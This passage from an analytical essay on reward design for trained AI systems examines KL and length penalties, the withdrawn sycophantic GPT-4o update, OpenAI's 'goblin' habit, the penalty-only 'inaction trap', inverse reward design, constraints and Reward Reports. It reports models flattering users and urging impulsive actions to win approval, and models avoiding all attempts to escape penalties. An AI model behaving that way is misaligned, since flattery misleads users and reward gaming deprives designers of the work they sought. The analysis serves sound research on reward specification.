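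*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on visual reasoning problems. The model trained without it learned faster at first, but its scores later declined while the other model's kept rising. The model without the penalty also did consistently worse on general benchmarks, which *APO* attributes to forgetting. Ziegler and colleagues had not listed retaining unrelated skills among the penalty's purposes, so a developer who checked their list before removing the penalty could have missed this purpose.

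Training with the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old skills. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with the usual penalty or with none became worse at solving a problem within several attempts, even as their first attempts improved. On problems unlike the training data, models solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before.

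The usual penalty is weak here. Suppose the original model uses each of two methods half the time, and training makes it abandon one. The average penalty cannot exceed 0.69β, because it is averaged only over answers the model still gives. At β = 0.001, that is less than a thousandth of the reward for a correct answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues instead average over the original model's answers, so the penalty grows without limit as a method disappears. They apply it only to problems that the original model almost always solved, and leave the model free to change on the rest. Both kinds of score improved. The new design separates two objectives that a single penalty had treated alike, preserving methods that work and exploring alternatives where they don't.

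The evidence on stability is harder to compare. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the KL penalty made training collapse when the reward came only at the end of a task. That penalty measured distance from a recent copy of the model, so it could limit sudden changes without preserving anything from the original. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a penalty with a weight of 0.001 did not stop the reward from falling to zero around step 900. The researchers tried no other weight in that test, and suspect that limiting the average change misses the few answers that destabilise training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty and found that a weight of 0.005 slowed the resulting collapse. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*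 (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues used other language models as judges and left the penalty out after it brought no improvement.

Two papers with the same formula and the same β may still use different penalties in practice, because programs estimate the KL divergence from samples and may do so differently. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that even an unbiased estimate of the divergence can push the model in the wrong direction on average. Some set-ups with this problem made training unstable or led to collapse.

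Several developers have looked for a compromise between keeping and removing the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues kept it for the first stage of training and dropped it for the second, when the model had a stronger starting point. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy, because the penalty had begun to dominate training. Each replacement lets the model move further, so nothing limits its total distance from the original. I expect this to preserve stability better than it preserves old skills. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes gradient regularization instead and reports better results than either keeping or removing the KL penalty.

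### Length penalties

Every token of reasoning takes time and computing power. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes length penalties as a way to cut verbose or redundant steps. The standard length penalty in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) is zero until an answer comes close to the maximum length, then increases linearly up to that limit.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters could still answer school-level maths problems correctly after training cut its reasoning by 90%. The problems were too easy for that model, so most of the reasoning was probably unnecessary. The paper also reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. A limit that works on easy problems may therefore be much too low for hard ones.

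Some length penalties also change which mistakes score best. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the length limit. If a model near the limit has a 40% chance of finishing correctly in time and otherwise runs over, continuing earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. Stopping with a wrong answer earns 0, which is better. This scoring assumes that an unfinished answer is worse than a wrong one. A company paying for computing time might agree, but a student checking homework might prefer an answer that is clearly unfinished to one that is wrong but convincing.

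The same reward has a second term, which divides the difference in length between correct answers by the standard deviation of those lengths. For two correct answers to an equally difficult question, the penalty is the same whether they are 1,000 and 1,010 tokens long or 1,000 and 2,000, so saving ten tokens can count as much as saving a thousand.

Many newer designs relax the penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* estimates difficulty from the model's success rate. In the simplest version of its formula, if the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, its correct answers receive a quarter of the usual penalty. This assumes that a low success rate means the problem needs longer reasoning, although the model might just lack a fact. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) states a similar assumption unusually openly, rewarding longer reasoning on difficult questions "under the assumption that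 *more* reasoning is *better*".

*Learning When to Stop* also tried to prevent its penalty from trading accuracy for brevity. It centred the penalty on zero, so that shortening every answer to a question couldn't raise their total reward. Accuracy could still fall, I think because training compares individual answers. If a short correct answer gains 0.1 and a long one loses 0.1, their average stays the same, but the model still learns to prefer the short one. Its later short answers may then be wrong more often.

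A length penalty can make reasoning longer. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), training without a penalty made the final answers grow rapidly, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, the reasoning and the answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without it. The penalty corrected the reward's tendency to favour long answers, which is a different purpose from saving computing power.

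A preference for length need not appear in the reward. In the first stage of training their model, Tang and colleagues added up the training signal over all tokens, which gave longer correct answers a stronger effect, in order to encourage longer reasoning. This worked, but it eventually produced circular and redundant text and made training unstable. They then retrained the original model on shortened correct answers and, for the next stage, divided the signal by each answer's length. An auditor who read only the rule for scoring answers would have missed both the preference and its removal.

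### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that a GPT-4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But rewarding approval assumes that a user's immediate reaction shows how good an answer is for them. A person who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy encouragement today and regret following it a month later. In its first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*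 (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't publish that signal or any weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Reward signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.8 | 0.5 |
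| User feedback | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With the primary signal alone, the candid answer scores higher than the flattering one. If the designer adds user feedback with a weight above 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the primary signal has not changed. Restraining flattery was an implicit objective of the old mixture, and it held only as long as no other signal favoured flattery too strongly.

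OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it launched the update, even though its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. It gave the update to a small number of users and measured their reactions, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but a model trained to earn approval should do well on that test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

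OpenAI's early assessment is that the new feedback signal, changes to memory and fresher data "may have played a part" in causing the problem. It doesn't report retraining the model without the feedback signal, so the evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem is stronger than the evidence that any one part did.

### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a more detailed investigation of a less serious problem. It describes how the company's models began filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

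OpenAI traced much of this to a reward for following the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style that users could select. Nerdy conversations accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training problems with and without creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

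This comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured answers containing creatures, but it doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would help separate the effect of the word from the effect of a playful style.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was active, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was inactive. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training and that reusing the model's answers as later training examples could reinforce it. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and that model used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training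 data. Because it made both changes, how much each contributed to any later fall in goblin mentions can't be determined from the fall alone.

### What a developer's retrospective can show

People outside the company can see whether a model flatters them or talks about goblins, but they can't retrain it with one reward removed. They have to rely on the developer for the list of reward signals, the test results and the order of events. A developer's retrospective can be good evidence on those points and can show that a particular failure is possible, but it can't establish how much one signal contributed unless it includes a controlled comparison.

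The developer also decides which failures to investigate in public and how much to reveal. Willison (2025), a commentator who had called OpenAI's first post on sycophancy "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Outsiders could understand much more about what had gone wrong after the second post, although the model had not changed between the two. Publishing paired answers with their scores under each reward signal would let outsiders check part of the explanation without access to the training.

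### Training on a penalty alone

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) aim to train agents that make phone calls and handle customer requests without breaking rules. A reward for the result alone would not penalise an agent that resolved a billing dispute but called outside business hours. Li and Shi published their code, which makes their penalty experiments easier for others to check.

In a simpler test of a penalty by itself, Qwen3-30B, an open language model, tried to prove theorems from the miniF2F benchmark in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The only reward signal was a deduction for steps that Lean rejected. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. A model that attempts nothing makes no errors, so it earns the highest possible total reward.

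Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. Adding a credit for desirable steps worked in only one of three runs, while all three signals without a penalty worked in every run. A reward for finishing the task may not be enough either. Suppose a finished proof earns 1, each rejected step loses 0.05, and an attempt typically includes ten rejected steps. Trying then scores better on average than doing nothing only if the chance of success is above 50%, which is unlikely early in training.

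The training method can make this worse. It compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the reward for success is the same for all of them and only the penalty makes their scores differ, so the attempt that did the least may score highest.

Li and Shi propose four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, such as a destructive command, and never a lack of progress.
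2. Keep the reward for the result as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action. Without the credit, their models learned more slowly and less reliably.
4. Make sure the model sometimes performs the correct action early in training, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and choose a target that it can't satisfy by a trick.

The fourth rule is also a warning against letting a model judge its own compliance. In one test, the judge caught every violation but wrongly flagged some acceptable actions, and training on its judgements produced a task success rate of zero. A fixed rule averaged a success rate of 0.33 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run, which is hard to reconcile with that spread.

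The full method did better on TerminalBench, where a model does tasks by typing commands into a computer. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13, so the model hadn't reduced harm simply by doing less. But it completed only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a more capable model. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which is another reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

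A poorly chosen rule can bring back the inaction trap. In a simulated airline service, general rules such as confirming before taking a risky action made the model avoid risky actions altogether, and its performance collapsed within a few rounds of training. Rules closer to the task, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem but did no better on average than rewarding the result alone. These rules could prevent forbidden changes to a booking but gave no information about which permitted change the customer wanted.

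## Ways to bring hidden assumptions into the open

People found most of the faults described so far by working through a formula's arithmetic or noticing a trained policy behaving oddly. Researchers have proposed several methods that depend less on luck. Some make the learner treat its reward as uncertain, while others change what designers write down or what they report afterwards.

### The written reward as evidence

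A designer usually has particular surroundings in mind when she writes a reward, and she checks that it works there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants, to be read together with the environment she wrote it for. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward the better it works in training:

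P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average return, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β describes the designer's skill. If one formula leads to behaviour worth 10 and another to behaviour worth 9, the designer is 2.7 times as likely to write the better one at β = 1, and 148 times as likely at β = 5.

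Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true reward:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor is the robot's prior belief. Calculating the result exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

In the paper's main example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't think about it. On a new map, a robot that takes her formula literally may drive straight through lava. On the training map, a true reward that heavily penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it. Under the model, Alice was therefore equally likely to write her formula in either case, so the robot can't learn anything about lava from it.

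The robot then plans for the worst case: it samples reward functions from its belief and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Suppose a short cut crosses two squares of lava and saves 0.4 in travel time, and the sampled weights on lava are −1, 0 and 1. Compared with the detour, the short cut scores −1.6 at worst, so the robot takes the detour.

A second test is closer to a shared penalty. The robot has two sensors, and during training both identify the terrain correctly, so it doesn't matter which one the reward uses. On the new map, lava looks like the target to the first sensor and like grass to the second. A literal robot may head for the lava if its reward uses the first sensor. The cautious robot can't tell which sensor Alice meant the reward to use, so it goes to a target that both sensors identify as the target.

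The cautious robot ended up on lava less often than the literal one in both tests, and also when it received 50 raw measurements per square and no indicator for lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The cautious robot did worse because its inference relied on behaviour planned on the already classified terrain, which made it harder to find both a reward that fits the behaviour and the right amount of uncertainty about that reward.

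No human designer took part; the researchers chose the rewards themselves or drew them at random. Their model of a designer's mistakes leaves out systematic ones. Each reward was a weighted sum of known features, which are quantities the robot measures. If no such sum comes close to the true reward, the robot can't infer it.

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will matter more than caution. The worst case also depends on which outcome counts as zero. They tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with the robot's average experience in training. Choosing a reference point is similar to choosing a baseline for an impact penalty, and the designer may not realise that anyone has made the choice.

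The robot also needs information about the environment its designer had in mind. Few of the driving papers fully described their training set-up, so someone would often have to reconstruct it.

### One environment at a time

A designer who wants one reward to work everywhere often finds that fixing it for one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate reward for each environment. They then look for a common reward that explains all of them, by multiplying the probabilities from the earlier model:

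P(true reward | all written rewards) ∝ P(written₁ | true) × … × P(writtenₙ | true) × P(true reward)

They tested this with 30 people who set reward weights for a robot crossing five small grids, and 60 who set them for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Everyone designed rewards both ways. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, was 69.8% lower.

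Part of the gain could have come from the statistical inference, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single reward each person wrote for all the environments. Separate rewards still led to less regret.

The five grids suited the method because each contained only some of the features that mattered. In follow-up studies with more varied grids, the reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The method worked best when each grid contained three or four of the five features. With all five in every grid, it did about as well as writing a single reward. It clearly saved time with five grids but not with three, seven or nine.

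The follow-up studies also found that harder grids took participants longer but led to rewards that worked better elsewhere. A grid is easy to design for when many different rewards produce the right route, so success on it gives little evidence about which reward is correct. A designer who tests only easy cases may therefore be satisfied with a reward whose assumptions she has barely tested.

The participants could see the correct route and only had to find weights that produced it. Real designers have to decide what counts as good behaviour, and they may leave out the same objective in every environment.

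Someone also has to choose the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let a program do this. For each candidate, the program estimates

information gain = present uncertainty − expected uncertainty after the designer's next reward

and shows her the environment with the largest gain. She revises her reward to work there, and the process repeats.

The task was to merge a simulated car into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded roads tended to repeat difficulties that earlier revisions had already fixed, while an almost empty road with two other cars caused a crash.

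Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own university then designed rewards for the same task over four rounds. The rewards they wrote with the method's help led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road. Some of the scenes that the experts rated worst broke none of these rules. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which an automatic test for crashes would not have caught.

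The program can only propose environments that its simulator can produce. In this study, the scenes differed in where the other cars and obstacles started, so the search could not have shown the experts an icy road. A designer who notices a missing objective can add a feature for it, and the program then reinterprets her earlier rewards with the new feature included.

### Limits in place of penalties

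Designers can also stop using penalties for things that must stay within a limit. A constrained problem has the form

minimise f subject to g ≤ ε

where f is the quantity to reduce, such as operating cost, g is the quantity under control, such as unmet demand, and ε is the limit. The penalised version minimises f + λg instead, so the designer chooses a price λ and has to accept whatever level of g results.

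Suppose an off-grid town can hold its unmet demand to u kilowatt-hours a month by spending 80/u on diesel. With a penalty of λ per unmet kilowatt-hour, the town minimizes the total 80/u + λu by choosing u so that λ = 80/u². A limit of 4 kWh corresponds to a penalty weight of 5, and the diesel costs 20. If the price of diesel doubles to 160/u, the same weight of 5 lets unmet demand rise to 5.7 kWh, and keeping it at 4 would take a weight of 10. With a constraint on unmet demand, the limit stays at 4 kWh and the diesel bill rises to 40.

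Which result is right depends on the owner's needs. An owner who values a lost kilowatt-hour at exactly 5 should let unmet demand rise when diesel becomes expensive. A hospital that needs a certain level of supply should not let it rise, so its penalty weight is right only for a particular diesel price, which the formula does not include.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should use constraints rather than penalties for any requirement that is not negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, but their reasons also apply to rewards. One reason is that the right penalty weight is hard to find. In one of their examples, a developer who wants a neural network to use about half of its connections has to train it seven times to find a suitable penalty.

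The alternative they demonstrate adjusts the weight during training:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η(g − ε)

The weight rises while the limit is broken and falls when there is room to spare, and η sets how fast it changes. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spanning six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of 70%, but 15 of 20 values of η did. With the adjusting weight, the classifier was 84% accurate at the 70% target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that met the limit most closely.

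The comparison puts penalties at a slight disadvantage. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a weight between 1 and 2.15 might well have reached the target, and a developer could have searched that range with a few more runs. The test shows that η is easier to set than λ, but it doesn't rule out a suitable λ.

In other problems no suitable weight exists, for the same reason that no pair of weights selected the balanced style for the hospital bus. A constraint can select that style, but the designer must apply it to every run, not just to the average. If comfort must be at least 4 out of 10 on every run, the balanced style wins. If only the average must reach 4, the bus can drive fast on 60% of runs and gently on the rest. This averages 6 for punctuality, above the balanced style's 4, but most passengers have a terrible ride.

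I think Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability matters most for hidden assumptions. They argue that lowering a penalty weight seems like routine tuning, even if it causes more blackouts, whereas raising a stated limit from 4 to 6 kWh visibly changes the requirement, so other people can object. They don't test whether developers who state limits relax them less often.

Their list of counterarguments is fair. Some quantities have no natural threshold, so a penalty suits them better. Training with constraints can also oscillate instead of converging. The simple update fails on one of their examples until they damp it, which adds another setting to choose. A model may also meet its limit on the training data but break it in use, though penalties have that problem too.

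Someone still has to choose the limit, and a number like 70% can be as arbitrary as a penalty weight. A designer might pick whatever level her last controller achieved. But a limit has units that the people affected can understand. Also, a weight that never stops rising often means that no policy can satisfy the limit.

### Scores kept apart

A designer who isn't ready to set a limit on unwanted outcomes can at least record them separately from the reward. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in five simulated power-system tasks. In one, a controller runs 54 generators on a transmission network. Its reward is minus the operating cost, and the program records overloaded lines and shortfalls in reserve capacity separately.

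| Controller | Operating cost per day | Line overload rate | Reserve shortfall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded for low cost | £1.58 million | 36% | 7% |
| PPO with adaptive penalties | £3.50 million | 6% | 0% |

A simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first costs £2.89 million a day. The other two columns of the table show that ordinary PPO achieves its apparent 45% saving partly by overloading lines and running short of reserves, which the reward alone doesn't reveal. The table also shows how much it costs to reduce violations, without anyone having to set a price on them in advance. Going from the first controller to the second costs an extra £1.92 million a day, and an operator can decide whether the fall in violations is worth it.

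The second controller adjusts its penalties much as Ramirez and colleagues recommend, but it still doesn't meet the line limits. When Pan and colleagues cut line capacity to 85%, the controller's overload rate rose to 16%, compared with 49% for ordinary PPO. These rates don't show how severe the overloads were.

Separating the violations doesn't prevent overlap among the terms left in the reward. Another task in the set, which covers a data centre with its own microgrid, still adds energy use, operating cost and carbon emissions into one reward. Buying a kilowatt-hour from the grid can raise all three, so a designer who increased the carbon weight would also increase the total penalty on grid electricity.

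*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) splits a simulated truck's reward into three scores, for safety, driver cost and energy cost. As the truck drives 3 km along a motorway, its controller chooses the speed, following distance and lane. The controller takes the weights on the three scores as an input, so an owner can change the trade-off without retraining it.

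The researchers tried 500 sets of weights in each of three traffic conditions and kept the policies that no other policy beat on both driver cost and energy cost. They excluded any policy that collided. But each policy drove only five times, and five drives without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 45%.

Two of the policies kept from the empty-road test never reached their destination. The table compares one of them with one of the lowest-penalty policies that did.

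| Average speed | Distance covered | Energy cost | Driver cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.63 m/s | 341 m | €0.16 | €2.79 | €2.95 |
| 21.15 m/s | 3,011 m | €1.76 | €1.98 | €3.74 |

The slow truck costs less because it runs out of time before using much electricity. Pathare and colleagues report success rates alongside the costs, so readers can see that the slow truck fails. An owner who adjusted only the weights could easily miss this. With weights of 0.1 on safety, 0.1 on driver cost and 0.8 on energy, and ignoring discounting, the slow truck scores −0.41, higher than the −1.17 for the truck that delivers.

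The safety score combines two objectives, giving €4.41 for reaching the destination and deducting €1,000 for a collision. An owner worried about crashes might raise the weight on safety, but that would also raise the reward for arriving, and the penalty for a collision would still equal the reward for about 227 arrivals. If the controller had separate scores for arriving and crashing, she could change the weight on one without changing the other.

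### Prices in money

All three of the truck's scores are in euros, with the driver at €50 an hour and electricity at €0.50 per kilowatt-hour. This makes the weights easy to interpret. With equal weights, the truck minimises its owner's real costs, and doubling the weight on time has the same effect as paying the driver €100 an hour. A haulage manager could spot a wrong price without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

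Some prices, such as the €1,000 for a collision, are much harder to justify. That figure is the share of an insurance claim that the truck's owner has to pay. It leaves out what the insurer pays, and it is the same whether the truck dents a bumper or kills someone. The reward therefore measures costs to the owner, although other road users bear much of the risk.

Knox and colleagues' calculation of acceptable crash risk can be used to find the crash rate at which, given this price, setting off is only as good as standing still. At the cheapest constant speed, a trip costs €3.68 and earns €0.73 after costs. A crash halfway loses about €1,002, and standing still until time runs out loses €2.78 in driver's pay. With equal weights and no discounting, the break-even rate is one collision in about 286 trips, or one every 860 km. That is more than twice the rate they estimated for drunk teenage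 drivers, although the truck also has a safety filter that blocks dangerous lane changes. Raising the collision cost to about €2,300 would lower the break-even rate only to that of the drunk drivers.

Prices in euros can also mislead if later euros count for less. Training used a discount factor of 0.98, and most steps last one second. The truck needs at least two minutes to arrive, so at the start of the trip the delivery payment counts for less than 9% of its value. With equal weights, I calculate that a trip at the cheapest speed has a discounted loss of about €1.00, compared with €0.68 for standing still. Delivery is profitable at the listed prices, so an auditor who checked only those would miss that discounting turns it into a loss.

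Comfort is even harder to price. The truck's reward includes the driver's wages but has no term for how the ride feels to her. A designer who insists on expressing every term in money may leave out anything without a price, or invent a number that looks more precise than it is. The A$5 for each unmet kilowatt-hour at Rockhampton is an invented number of this kind, although stating it in dollars at least lets the households disagree with it.

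### Reward Reports

The remaining method is documentation. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports in 2022 for systems that learn from rewards. Each report covers what the designers want the system to optimise and why, what they assume about its surroundings, how they test it, and who is responsible for it. The designers update the report whenever they change the system, so later readers can see when the designers made an assumption and whether anyone has revisited it.

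The proposal's worked examples show that someone can fill in such a report, but not that companies keep reports for systems in use or that keeping one uncovers mistakes. To test whether writing a report helps uncover mistakes, researchers could give two groups of designers the same flawed reward function, ask only one group to write a report, and count how many people in each group find the flaw.

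How designers describe the purpose of each term greatly affects how visible its hidden assumptions are. For example, Atef and colleagues listed a purpose for the battery-level penalty that describes only what the term does. It doesn't mention keeping a reserve for outages or reducing wear, the reasons an owner might care.

### Would any of these have caught the shuttle's penalty?

The hospital shuttle is a good common test. As before, the designer deducts 2 from the reward for each unit of motor effort. Each unit uses 1 kWh and, when passengers are aboard, causes half a unit of discomfort. A brisk run takes 3 extra units of effort and adds 5 to the reward for arriving sooner.

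Many pairs of weights on energy and discomfort fit the daytime penalty exactly. The table shows how much better or worse a brisk run scores than a gentle one under three of these pairs. The designer's real weights are 1 and 2.

| Weights on energy and discomfort | By day, with passengers | At night, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | +2 |
| 0 and 4 | −1 | +5 |

**Inverse reward design** would reveal the ambiguity if the bus measured energy and discomfort separately. All three pairs explain the daytime reward equally well, so the right way to drive at night would be uncertain. If the bus planned for the worst case, it would drive gently because a brisk run might score −1, repeating the mistake that the original penalty causes. Planning for the average would give the right answer here, and asking the designer would be better still.

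**Writing a reward for each environment** would expose the problem once she reached the night runs. To make the empty bus drive briskly, she would have to set the effort penalty below 1.67, but the daytime runs need it above 1.67. If the reward penalizes only energy, no weight fits both, so the common reward must also penalize discomfort. This method would still depend on her thinking to include a night run.

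He and Dragan's search could do that for her. If the three pairs are equally likely and the designer makes no mistakes, another daytime run provides no information, because the bus should drive gently under all of them. A night run provides about 0.9 of the 1.6 bits needed to identify the pair, so the search would choose it if the simulator includes empty buses. A low Trajectory Alignment Coefficient could reveal the same conflict, but only if someone includes clips of night runs.

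A limit on effort would repeat the mistake. Suppose a gentle run takes 2 units of effort and a brisk one takes 5. A limit of 4 keeps the passengers comfortable by day but needlessly slows the empty bus at night. If the designer instead limited discomfort to 1.5 and penalised energy use at 1 per kilowatt-hour, the bus would drive gently by day and briskly at night. The constraint helps only after she realises she has two objectives, although having to justify a limit on "effort" might prompt her to ask what the limit is for.

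Separate scores have the same weakness. If the bus records energy and discomfort separately, the night runs will show zero discomfort but an unchanged penalty. If it records only punctuality and effort, the effort score will still combine energy and discomfort, just as the truck's safety score combines arriving and crashing.

Comparing a penalty with the actual monetary cost can reveal a hidden assumption without a new sensor. If the bus company pays 1 for each kilowatt-hour and the penalty is 2, the price of electricity accounts for half of the penalty, and someone can ask what the other half is for. This comparison works less well when prices are uncertain, because a designer can explain away the difference as a safety margin.

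Writing a report could be the easiest way to catch the problem if the designer knew that she was relying on the penalty for two purposes. She would list both beside the one term, and a colleague might ask whether serving one always serves the other. But if she had adopted the penalty only because it made the bus drive well in daytime tests, she might write "saves electricity" and not mention the passengers.
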